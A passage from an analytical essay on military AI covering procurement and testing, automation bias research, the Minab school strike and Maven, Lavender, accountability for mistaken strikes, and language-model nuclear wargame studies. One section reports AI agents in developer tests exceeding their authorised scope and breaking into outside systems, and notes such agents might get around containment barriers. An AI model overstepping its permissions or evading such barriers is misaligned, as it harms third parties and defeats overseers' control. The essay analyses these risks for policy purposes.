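Ding's argument depends on contact with operators, not on the speed of iterative development, since a programme could release software every week without consulting a soldier. He is sceptical of the Pentagon's enthusiasm for agile methods, which officials usually justify by efficiency. An assessment by the Software Engineering Institute found that the department praised these methods much more than it practised them.

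Maven is a programme that uses AI to analyse images for the military. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). The contracts were too vague for officials to hold vendors to the weekly deliveries that agile development needs. Officials are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. Fixing requirements too early can lock in a bad design, but officials need some requirements to judge a vendor's work.

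Frequent releases also increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose testers need 3,000 error-free trials to rule out an error that occurs more than once in 1,000 uses. If a program changes every month instead of once every five years, they would need to run 60 sets of trials over those five years instead of one, or 180,000 trials in total, unless they can show that old results still apply. They can often show this for ordinary software by tracing which parts of the code a change affects. This is much harder for a model trained on data, because retraining it to correct one behaviour can alter others.

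Iterative development therefore probably reduces the risk from confusing screens and mistaken assumptions about how crews work, the faults Ding documents best. But it can increase the risk from inadequately tested updates. Much depends on where users first try a release. Kessel Run rehearsed its repairs on a copy, where a mistake would do no harm, whereas a missile crew that receives an update during a battle would be testing it on real aircraft.

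Ding accepts that continuous delivery may be the wrong method for systems like nuclear command and control. He also thinks fixed stages suit hardware better than software, because hardware has fewer and more predictable ways to fail. This helps reconcile his theory with the success of SUBSAFE's strict requirements for submarines. An autonomous weapon combines hardware and software, so its makers might reasonably freeze the design of the fuse while they keep revising the operator's screen.

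### Models from private laboratories

Military operators have even less say in the design of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, than sailors had in the design of Aegis. Companies train these models mainly for civilian customers, before the military has written any requirements. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to Stanford researchers whom GAO cites.

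Unlike RCA and Raytheon, these companies release new versions often and get complaints from huge numbers of users, so they tend to discover an awkward interface quickly. But few of those users are looking for a missile launcher in a blurred thermal image, and a fault that matters only in that job could go unnoticed however much civilians use the system.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. Officials often bought AI as a service, with the vendor continuously supplying the model and its output. Sometimes nobody in government had asked for AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies for federal agencies, bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot that the vendor had added. A military unit could also acquire a model inside a product it bought for something else.

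A model's developer can examine its training data and internal workings and compare many versions before release, but may know little about how a classified unit uses it. The military knows how the model is used but can often test only the finished product. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet. Officials at all five agencies GAO spoke to said they had too few experts, such as data scientists.

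Contracts can also limit testing. The federal disaster agency used an existing contract to save time, then found that it could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. White House guidance on buying AI recommends that independent evaluations use data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble what the system will encounter in use. For a targeting model, that would mean a secret collection of realistic, correctly labeled battlefield images, which only a military could assemble.

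A soldier may notice a strange answer without knowing whether the model, the question or bad data caused it. The developer could investigate, but might never receive the classified record of what happened. Even within the government, one office may not learn what another has discovered. GAO found that the agencies it studied, including the Pentagon, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and the Pentagon agreed to start doing so.

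Test results apply only to the version tested, so they may not hold after an update. Suppose a model misidentifies 20 of 1,000 test images and its replacement misidentifies only ten. If the old model identified eight of those ten correctly, crews who have learned the old model's weaknesses will not expect those errors. A unit that compares only average error rates would miss this problem.

GSA runs new versions of leading models through a set of tests and compares the results over time, partly to decide whether the new versions are worth their higher prices. A military could go further and write contracts that require the developer to give notice before any change, let the military keep using a version it has tested, and promptly report faults the developer finds elsewhere. An old version would still have its faults, however.

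Two disclosures in 2026 make fault reports seem especially important. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both won Pentagon contracts the year before, disclosed that AI agents in their own tests had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into other organisations' systems. Agents are programs that carry out a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision. The developers had far more access to these models than any customer gets, but did not prevent the break-ins. An agent that a military builds on a commercial model could inherit the same tendency, and careful operators would have no way to see it in advance.

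The disclosures are limited evidence because the break-ins occurred during tests of hacking ability, and there is no public evidence that a model in military service has done anything similar. A developer might also correct the behaviour before it sells the model. But a correction that works in the developer's tests could fail on a classified network with different tools and instructions, where the developer may not be able to check it.

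The military can still limit the damage from a fault it inherits. It can restrict which networks, files and weapons an agent can reach, and enforce those limits with separate software that the agent cannot change. Engineers can do this without understanding the model's inner workings, but they need to test the barriers against the model itself, because an agent that can break into an outside company's computers may also get around the barriers.

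## Whether human approval catches machine-aided errors

When a fault survives design and testing, most militaries rely on a person to catch it before a weapon fires. Pentagon officials defend their use of AI largely by pointing to this human check. CNN's Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". But a person asked to approve a decision can prevent a mistake only if they can see it and have the time and authority to refuse.

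### Experiments on advice from machines

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine gave no warning, which is harder to notice afterward.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for automation bias in a security task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answer after hearing advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn registered their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later.

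People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also varied with how hard the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them worse reviewers by turning distrust into overconfidence. The survey can't establish that a course would have this effect, because Horowitz and Kahn measured people's experience with AI and did not assign it, and people who seek out AI may differ in other ways from people who avoid it.

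The survey used ordinary adults because the researchers saw no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this by giving the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. People who choose a military career might have been more careful to begin with.

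This is the best experimental evidence for the hopeful view, but it is limited. About 45% of the cadets invited took part, for a very small amount of course credit, and the median participant finished in 12 minutes. The study did not test how they would decide when exhausted or when a superior was waiting for an answer.

The order of the steps may matter even more. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, but an officer who opens a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiment may therefore understate automation bias in real targeting. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to require reviewers to record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation.

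Better software won't necessarily prevent these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of them with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. They also point out that AI's mistakes now tend to be plausible rather than obvious. This is a particular concern with language models, which can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. To check that reasoning, a reviewer has to go back to its sources, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to compare an aircraft label with a picture.

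People can also err by rejecting machine output that is correct. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of this algorithm aversion, in which a crew under stress rejected correct information from its computer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. It operated openly and had its own website.

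The death toll is disputed. The fullest account of the strike is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Lyngaas cites an Iranian state media figure of 168 children killed, which may be the total death toll misreported as the number of children.

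The only public official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the report, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

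The Pentagon began its own full investigation in March. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the midterms. It had apparently still not come out by early December. Outsiders know about its contents only from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Newspapers in several countries have repeated the officials' account, but this is not independent confirmation.

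Those officials and earlier press reports describe this sequence:

- By about 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.
- In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged a note in a tool that had no connection to the main target database.
- Others reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility.
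- In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left planners less time to finish their target lists.
- Staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, with many others, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at it, partly because Hegseth had cut those offices and partly because planners had left the remaining staff out.

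The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images that old would date from around 2019, after the commercial image that shows the football pitch. Perhaps the military's images were older or less clear than that, in which case newer images would fix the problem. Or perhaps the people who looked at them missed what they showed, which newer images would not fix.

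The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Central Command, which ran the campaign, used it here. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a new war would be unthinkable.

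General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, has said he helped build the system behind the pace of more than 1,000 targets a day. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and before this attack Maven cut much of that work to minutes. In an earlier trial that Kahn and colleagues describe, 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a proposed target is a school.

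Careful review was possible despite the pace. The Minab site was a fixed building that planners had chosen before the war began, whereas a Patriot crew may have seconds to identify a moving aircraft. If a thorough check took two hours, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 hours of work, which 50 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in four days. Commanders who wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond may have seen even a short delay as a disadvantage. But the school had been there for years, and someone could have done most of the checking long before February.

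### What is known of AI's part

Military Times reports that former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame" because people had kept the data that went into Maven. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The error probably began with the record, which was wrong before anyone loaded it into Maven. Officers working with paper files could have bombed the same building. But the officials who described the Pentagon inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the software. These staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

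This looks like the second form of automation bias, in which people assume nothing is wrong because the machine hasn't flagged a problem. If the officials are right, AI contributed to the disaster without misidentifying anything. Staff may have checked less because they thought the software was checking for them.

Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The staff's expectation was therefore not absurd, but they were apparently relying on a safeguard that did not yet exist.

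It is not publicly known whether a language model had any role in choosing the school. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Military Times says it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. No published evidence shows how Claude treated this site or whether it had access to the 2019 note.

Military Times also cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure object recognition. People often raise them in connection with Minab, but a system could recognise every building in a photograph and still carry an outdated label for one of them. The figures are also two years old, which is a long time for this kind of software.

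### Lavender and the meaning of approval

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They cited six unnamed intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

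The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the army. In a footnote, they judge that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But they rely on later newspaper reporting, and the army has not published records showing how long reviews took or how often reviewers refused a target. The officers' claims remain serious testimony, but outsiders cannot verify either those claims or the army's denial.

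If the officers are right, human approval was close to a formality. Kahn and colleagues' account implies that people did exercise judgment, but mostly beforehand, when commanders decided how much doubt to tolerate. On that account, commanders foresaw and accepted some mistaken killings, which more careful reviewers working to the same standard could not have prevented.

The reported check on a target's sex would also be a poor test even if officers always performed it carefully, because it could expose a mistaken identification only when the person was a woman. It would miss a male civilian wrongly identified as a target, which was presumably the more common and more dangerous mistake.

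### How many errors reviewers can catch

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors, four remain. These numbers are invented, but in any such case the number of remaining errors depends on how many targets the software recommends, how often it is wrong, and what share of its errors reviewers catch.

If half of the 20 errors come from an outdated database, and the reviewers check each target against the same database, they will catch eight of the other ten errors and none from the database, so 12 remain. A second team using the same database would catch one or two more. If all 20 errors came from the database, both teams could do their checks perfectly and still miss all of them.

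| Situation | Wrong targets before review | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80% of all errors | 20 | 4 |
| Half the errors come from a database the reviewers also use | 20 | 12 |
| The same, with a second team using that database | 20 | about 10 |
| Better software, but reviewers catch only 20% | 5 | 4 |

The last row shows how automation bias could cancel an improvement in the software. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% but reviewers relax in response and catch only one error in five, as many wrong targets get through as before.

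Reviewers also reject some correct targets. If they reject 5% of the 980 correct ones, they will turn down 49 of them along with the 16 wrong ones they catch, so about three of every four refusals will be mistaken. A commander who looked into a few refusals might decide that the reviewers were obstructing the campaign, even though they were preventing most of the errors.

A military could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by putting deliberately wrong targets on the list during exercises and counting how many they find. If they found 40 of 50, their true detection rate would probably be between about two-thirds and 90%. Some of the planted errors should come from outdated records, because a test that used only blurred pictures would not reveal the weakness that mattered in Minab.

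### When human review does help

The strongest evidence for human review in the Minab case is that an analyst noticed in 2019, seven years before the strike, that the site had changed. The military lost the warning because its databases were not connected. On this reading, the case supports keeping human reviewers and acting on their warnings.

People can also draw on evidence that nobody has put into the system. A reviewer who searched for the school's name or opened a public map might have found it within minutes. NORAD's officers had the same advantage in 1980, when they could ask whether any sensor had detected the missiles on the screen. In both cases, review helps more because it adds a second source of information than because people have better judgment. Software can use a second source too, and some targeting experts want it to compare target lists automatically with services such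 as Google Maps. It is probably sensible to have software search every record and people examine whatever looks odd.

Ukrainian drone makers have a more practical reason to keep a person involved. Every company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, said automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. These companies sell automation, so they have no obvious bias against it, but they also have an interest in appearing responsible.

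A machine's stated confidence is no substitute for an operator's judgment. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. An operator may at least realise when a picture is unclear.

But more human control does not always make a system safer. In a Perry World House article, Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier because the computer handles the launch better. She thinks a "human in the loop" can give a false sense of security. She is still hopeful about armed forces in particular, since they can train, test and give orders to their users in a way that few companies can.

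It is reasonable to hope that human approval will catch machine-aided errors in planned strikes on fixed targets, where reviewers can have recent images, a separate source and several days to check. But the United States had the money and specialists to provide all three before 28 February, and the school was still on the target list.

### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Officials often add that someone will answer for any error, so approvers have a reason to be careful. At a panel in March 2026, Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, formerly Central Command's director of intelligence, said a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". Past cases give limited support for this claim.

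On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone crew and its analysts followed a white Toyota they believed was carrying a bomb. Three days earlier, a suicide attack had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives were water containers. The drone's missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

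The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of law, according to a Pentagon news account by Vergun. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The Washington Times (2021) reported that video showed a child at the compound minutes before the strike, but the people watching had missed the child. Said stressed that he had weeks to study what they had to judge within hours. Nobody has suggested that AI chose the target, so people working together can make this kind of mistake without AI.

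In December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish no one. Steven Kwon, who led Ahmadi's organisation, had already asked how there could be a mistake if "no one acted wrongly", according to Common Dreams (2021).

The Navy did not discipline anyone over the *Vincennes* either, and it later gave her captain a medal for his time in command. The Air Force relieved several colonels and withdrew dozens of airmen's nuclear certification after the flight from Minot, though it hurt nobody. India dismissed three air force officers after one of its missiles flew into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, though it killed nobody.

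These militaries punished people in the two cases where no one died, but not in the two where ten and 290 people died. The most likely explanation is that discipline depends on whether someone broke a procedure, not on how much harm resulted. The airmen at Minot had skipped checks that a manual required, and India said its officers had departed from standard procedures. The crews in the other two cases had only misread ambiguous information.

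Sullivan might instead say the pattern arose because the people who died on the airliner and in Kabul were foreigners with little power to demand an answer. But an attack on American soldiers in the same war as Minab suggests this cannot be the whole explanation. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Witnesses said nobody had fortified the post against drones. The Army's investigation concluded that commanders had made every effort to prevent deaths, but several families told reporters they saw a lack of accountability, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Four or five cases are too few to settle this, and each military had its own rules.

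If discipline depends on whether officers followed procedure, it offers little protection against errors like the one in Minab. Vetting was optional, so an officer who skipped it may have broken no rule. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. As the software improves, relying on it will become more reasonable, and fewer of the remaining mistakes will be anyone's fault. The Pentagon could change this by making vetting compulsory and requiring a named officer to confirm when someone last checked each record.

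### Blame, deterrence and concealment

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that operator had little real control. An officer who approves 100 recommendations in an hour would be an obvious person to blame.

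Blame can also fall on no one. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) uses the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that shift human responsibility onto a technology or a process. So far, this better fits what is known about Minab. Palantir points to the data, which the government was responsible for, while some military staff thought Palantir's software would check it. The Pentagon says responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, but it has not announced any punishment. It could still single out a junior analyst when it publishes its report.

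Punishment can deter people from knowingly taking risks, such as skipping a required check to save an hour, but it can't deter mistakes they don't notice. Punishment also encourages people to hide errors, so investigators of mistaken strikes could protect analysts and operators as air forces protect witnesses after a crash.

Much of the concealment in these cases, however, seems to have happened at higher levels, where protecting junior witnesses would not have changed it. After the Kabul strike, officials said there were "no indications" of harm to civilians, but according to Truthout, Central Command records that The New York Times later obtained showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school in Minab, yet in July Donald Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.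 That same month CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

More strikes can also mean fewer investigations. The Intercept (2021) cites a Washington Post finding that the American military investigated far fewer air attacks for civilian deaths as its attacks increased late in the Afghan war. A force that hits 1,000 targets a day would need far more investigators to keep up.

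The military did learn something from the Kabul strike, although it punished no one. The Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm after the strike. Said's recommendations were narrower. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised them for covering only strikes in self-defence against an imminent threat, so they would not have applied to a planned attack like the one on Minab. The wider reforms might have applied, but they depended on offices that a later defence secretary was able to cut.

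Congress is considering a more durable remedy for secrecy, a provision in the House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline for as long as it described the investigation as ongoing, as it still did in October. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

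## Whether one military's caution prevents escalation

Testing, review and discipline can make an armed force less dangerous to its own side and to civilians. Whether they prevent a war also depends on how a rival government interprets the force's actions, since it cannot see the intentions behind them. A country that fears a surprise attack may disperse its aircraft, fuel its missiles and move air defence batteries toward the border, much as a country planning an attack would. The steps one state takes to protect itself can therefore make another feel less safe, which political scientists call the security dilemma.

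In a simple model of a crisis, one cautious side can stop escalation, but only if its restraint offsets the other side's reactions. Suppose each side answers the other's latest increase in readiness with an increase of its own. If A's increases are 20% larger than B's and B's are 20% smaller than A's, the increases shrink by 4% each round (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96) and the crisis slowly fades. If B's increases are 50% larger than A's, A has to keep its own below two-thirds the size of B's to stop the escalation. Holding back that far may leave A exposed. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the possibility that one side decides war is unavoidable and attacks.

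### Offensive plans and the mobilisations of 1914

Three American political scientists argued in 1984 that military organisations make this problem worse: Barry Posen in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Jack Snyder in *The Ideology of the Offensive*, and Stephen Van Evera in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*. They differ in detail but agree that officers, left to themselves, tend to prefer attacking to defending. An attacker chooses the time and place, so its army can carry out the plan it has practised. Offensive plans also help justify larger budgets and more independence from politicians.

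A more innocent reason to prefer fixed plans is that moving a million men by rail takes years of timetabling, and a staff that improvises may strand them without food or ammunition. But the rehearsed routines that keep a force from hurting itself can leave its government with few choices in a crisis.

The test case is the summer of 1914. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilise only the Russian districts facing Austria. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the general one they would need if Germany joined in, and on 30 July he ordered general mobilisation. Russia's army could then have waited behind its border for weeks, but Germany's plan allowed no such pause. The German staff expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready, so German troops had to seize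 the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising.

On 1 August the Kaiser briefly and wrongly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, so he asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke told him this was impossible. The staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment the year before.

Many historians doubt that this was a war nobody chose. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had accepted the risk of a general war, and in part wanted one, because they hoped to expand. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), found that politicians understood what mobilisation would lead to and were not controlled by their generals. Keir Lieber, in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), argued that German planners expected a long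 and costly war, and so did not believe attacking would be easy. Elizabeth Kier showed a counterexample to the general theory in *Imagining War* (1997), where the French army chose a defensive doctrine between the world wars after politicians had cut conscription to one year.

These objections weaken the claim that military habits caused the war, but they count less against the narrower claim that German plans left very little time for anyone to change his mind. A government that has knowingly accepted a risk of war might still back down if it has another week.

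AI Frontiers finds a belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first, and compares it with the belief before 1914 that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Those technologies in fact favoured the defender. Rivals can't judge each other's software as easily as they can count each other's ships, so the belief about AI could last until a war tested it.

Posen described another danger in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). A navy that hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys may also sink some that carry nuclear missiles, and the enemy could take this for an attempt to disarm it. Better sensors and autonomous vessels would make the hunt more effective and more alarming to a state already worried about its ability to retaliate, even if every vessel worked as designed.

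### Officers' advice in Cold War crises

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), by Richard Betts, supports the hopeful view more than the theory of the offensive would suggest. Betts examined the advice that American officers gave presidents from the end of the Second World War to Vietnam. He found that senior officers were generally no keener than civilian advisers to start using force, and that their advice carried the most weight when they opposed intervention. In 1954, for example, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured air strikes to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, but the Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, argued strongly against getting involved, and President Eisenhower did not intervene.

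Officers were usually cautious before a president decided to fight, but afterwards they tended to want more force, sooner and with fewer political limits. The Cuban crisis was an exception to this initial caution, since the Joint Chiefs favoured attacking the island.

Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver found a similar pattern over a longer period in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (2002). Between 1816 and 1992, the United States was less likely to start a military dispute when more of its political leaders were veterans, but it used more force in the disputes it did start. Their study covers politicians with military experience, not serving officers, and both works cover only the United States.

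These findings are compatible with Posen's, because an officer can dislike the idea of a war and still want to attack first if it comes. This kind of caution works best when there is a clear decision about whether to fight. It offers less protection in a crisis that grows through small steps, such as alerts and drone patrols, that nobody regards as starting a war.

### Three mistakes that did not start wars

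On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed hundreds of kilometres off its route to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. The airliner's crew had apparently left the autopilot in the wrong mode. Soviet air defence confused the plane with an American reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and never properly identified it. Officers in the region were also afraid of letting an intruder escape. Their superiors had reprimanded them that spring after American naval aircraft flew unopposed over one of the Kuril Islands, which probably made them quicker to shoot.

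On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defence crews expected retaliation. The authorities had left the airspace open to airliners. According to Iran's inquiry, a crew had moved its missile launcher and left it misaligned by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission. A Guards commander said the man had ten seconds to decide. Canadian investigators called Iran's account misleading but found no evidence of premeditation.

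India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022. The Indian Air Force later told a court that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached. The missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in response but held back because something seemed wrong.

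None of these errors did much damage to a rival's armed forces or suggested that more attacks were coming. The attack on the Korean airliner killed about 60 Americans, including a congressman, and President Reagan called it a massacre, but it did not affect American defences. The dead on the Ukrainian flight included many Iranians and people living in Canada, so it gave neither Iran nor the United States a reason to strike the other. Iran's missiles had killed no Americans, and both governments had begun to signal that they wanted to stop. The Indian missile was alone and unarmed, and it arrived in peacetime.

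In all three incidents, the government on the other side had time to wait and used it. Prompt, honest communication doesn't explain these outcomes. The Soviet Union took five days to admit what it had done, Iran took three, and India took two. Pakistan also complained that the Indian military had not used the hotline between the two countries.

One military's caution may not prevent escalation when fighting is already under way. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases during four days of fighting. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead. If an Indian crew had launched a missile by accident then, Pakistani officers would have had little reason to think it was a mistake.

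AI could have helped in some of these cases. Software that compared the Iranian radar track with civilian flight data might have recognised the airliner, but software that used only the misaligned launcher's data would probably have made the same mistake faster.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tried to study escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move at the same time as its rival. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance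 that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and the rival could not tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. In 16 games, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, one aimed at the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of these the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options involving a concession.

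Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on escalation. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but it escalated sharply and won six of eight games with a time limit. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents this as one of the findings most relevant to policy, because a model that seems safe in one test may not be in another. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves.

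The rules of the game probably explain part of the aggression. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding was therefore a losing move, and a model could win after using nuclear weapons. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism and also objects to the accident rule, which could only make a chosen action more escalatory.

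*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives another reason not to be surprised. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts does not learn from the private discussions in which officials express doubts. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

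A larger study found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to do so in 8% to 22% of answers. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

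Part of the gap between the two studies arises because small chances add up over many choices. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). That is half the rate Payne found, so his scoring rules, or the way the models escalated in response to each other, probably account for much of the rest. The studies also used different scenarios and mostly different model versions.

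Jensen and colleagues' most useful result for a military may be that the models' answers were unstable. They asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two officers who consulted the same model could get opposite advice and not know it unless they compared answers.

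None of this is strong evidence about what armed forces would do. A model answering a prompt has no allies to consult, no subordinates who might object and no population to lose. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive, but the experts knew they were playing a game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by a researcher building on the King's work, also argues that the abstract scenarios in that work give limited insight into real escalation, and proposes more concrete ones that draw on exercises with people.

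### Who would let a model decide

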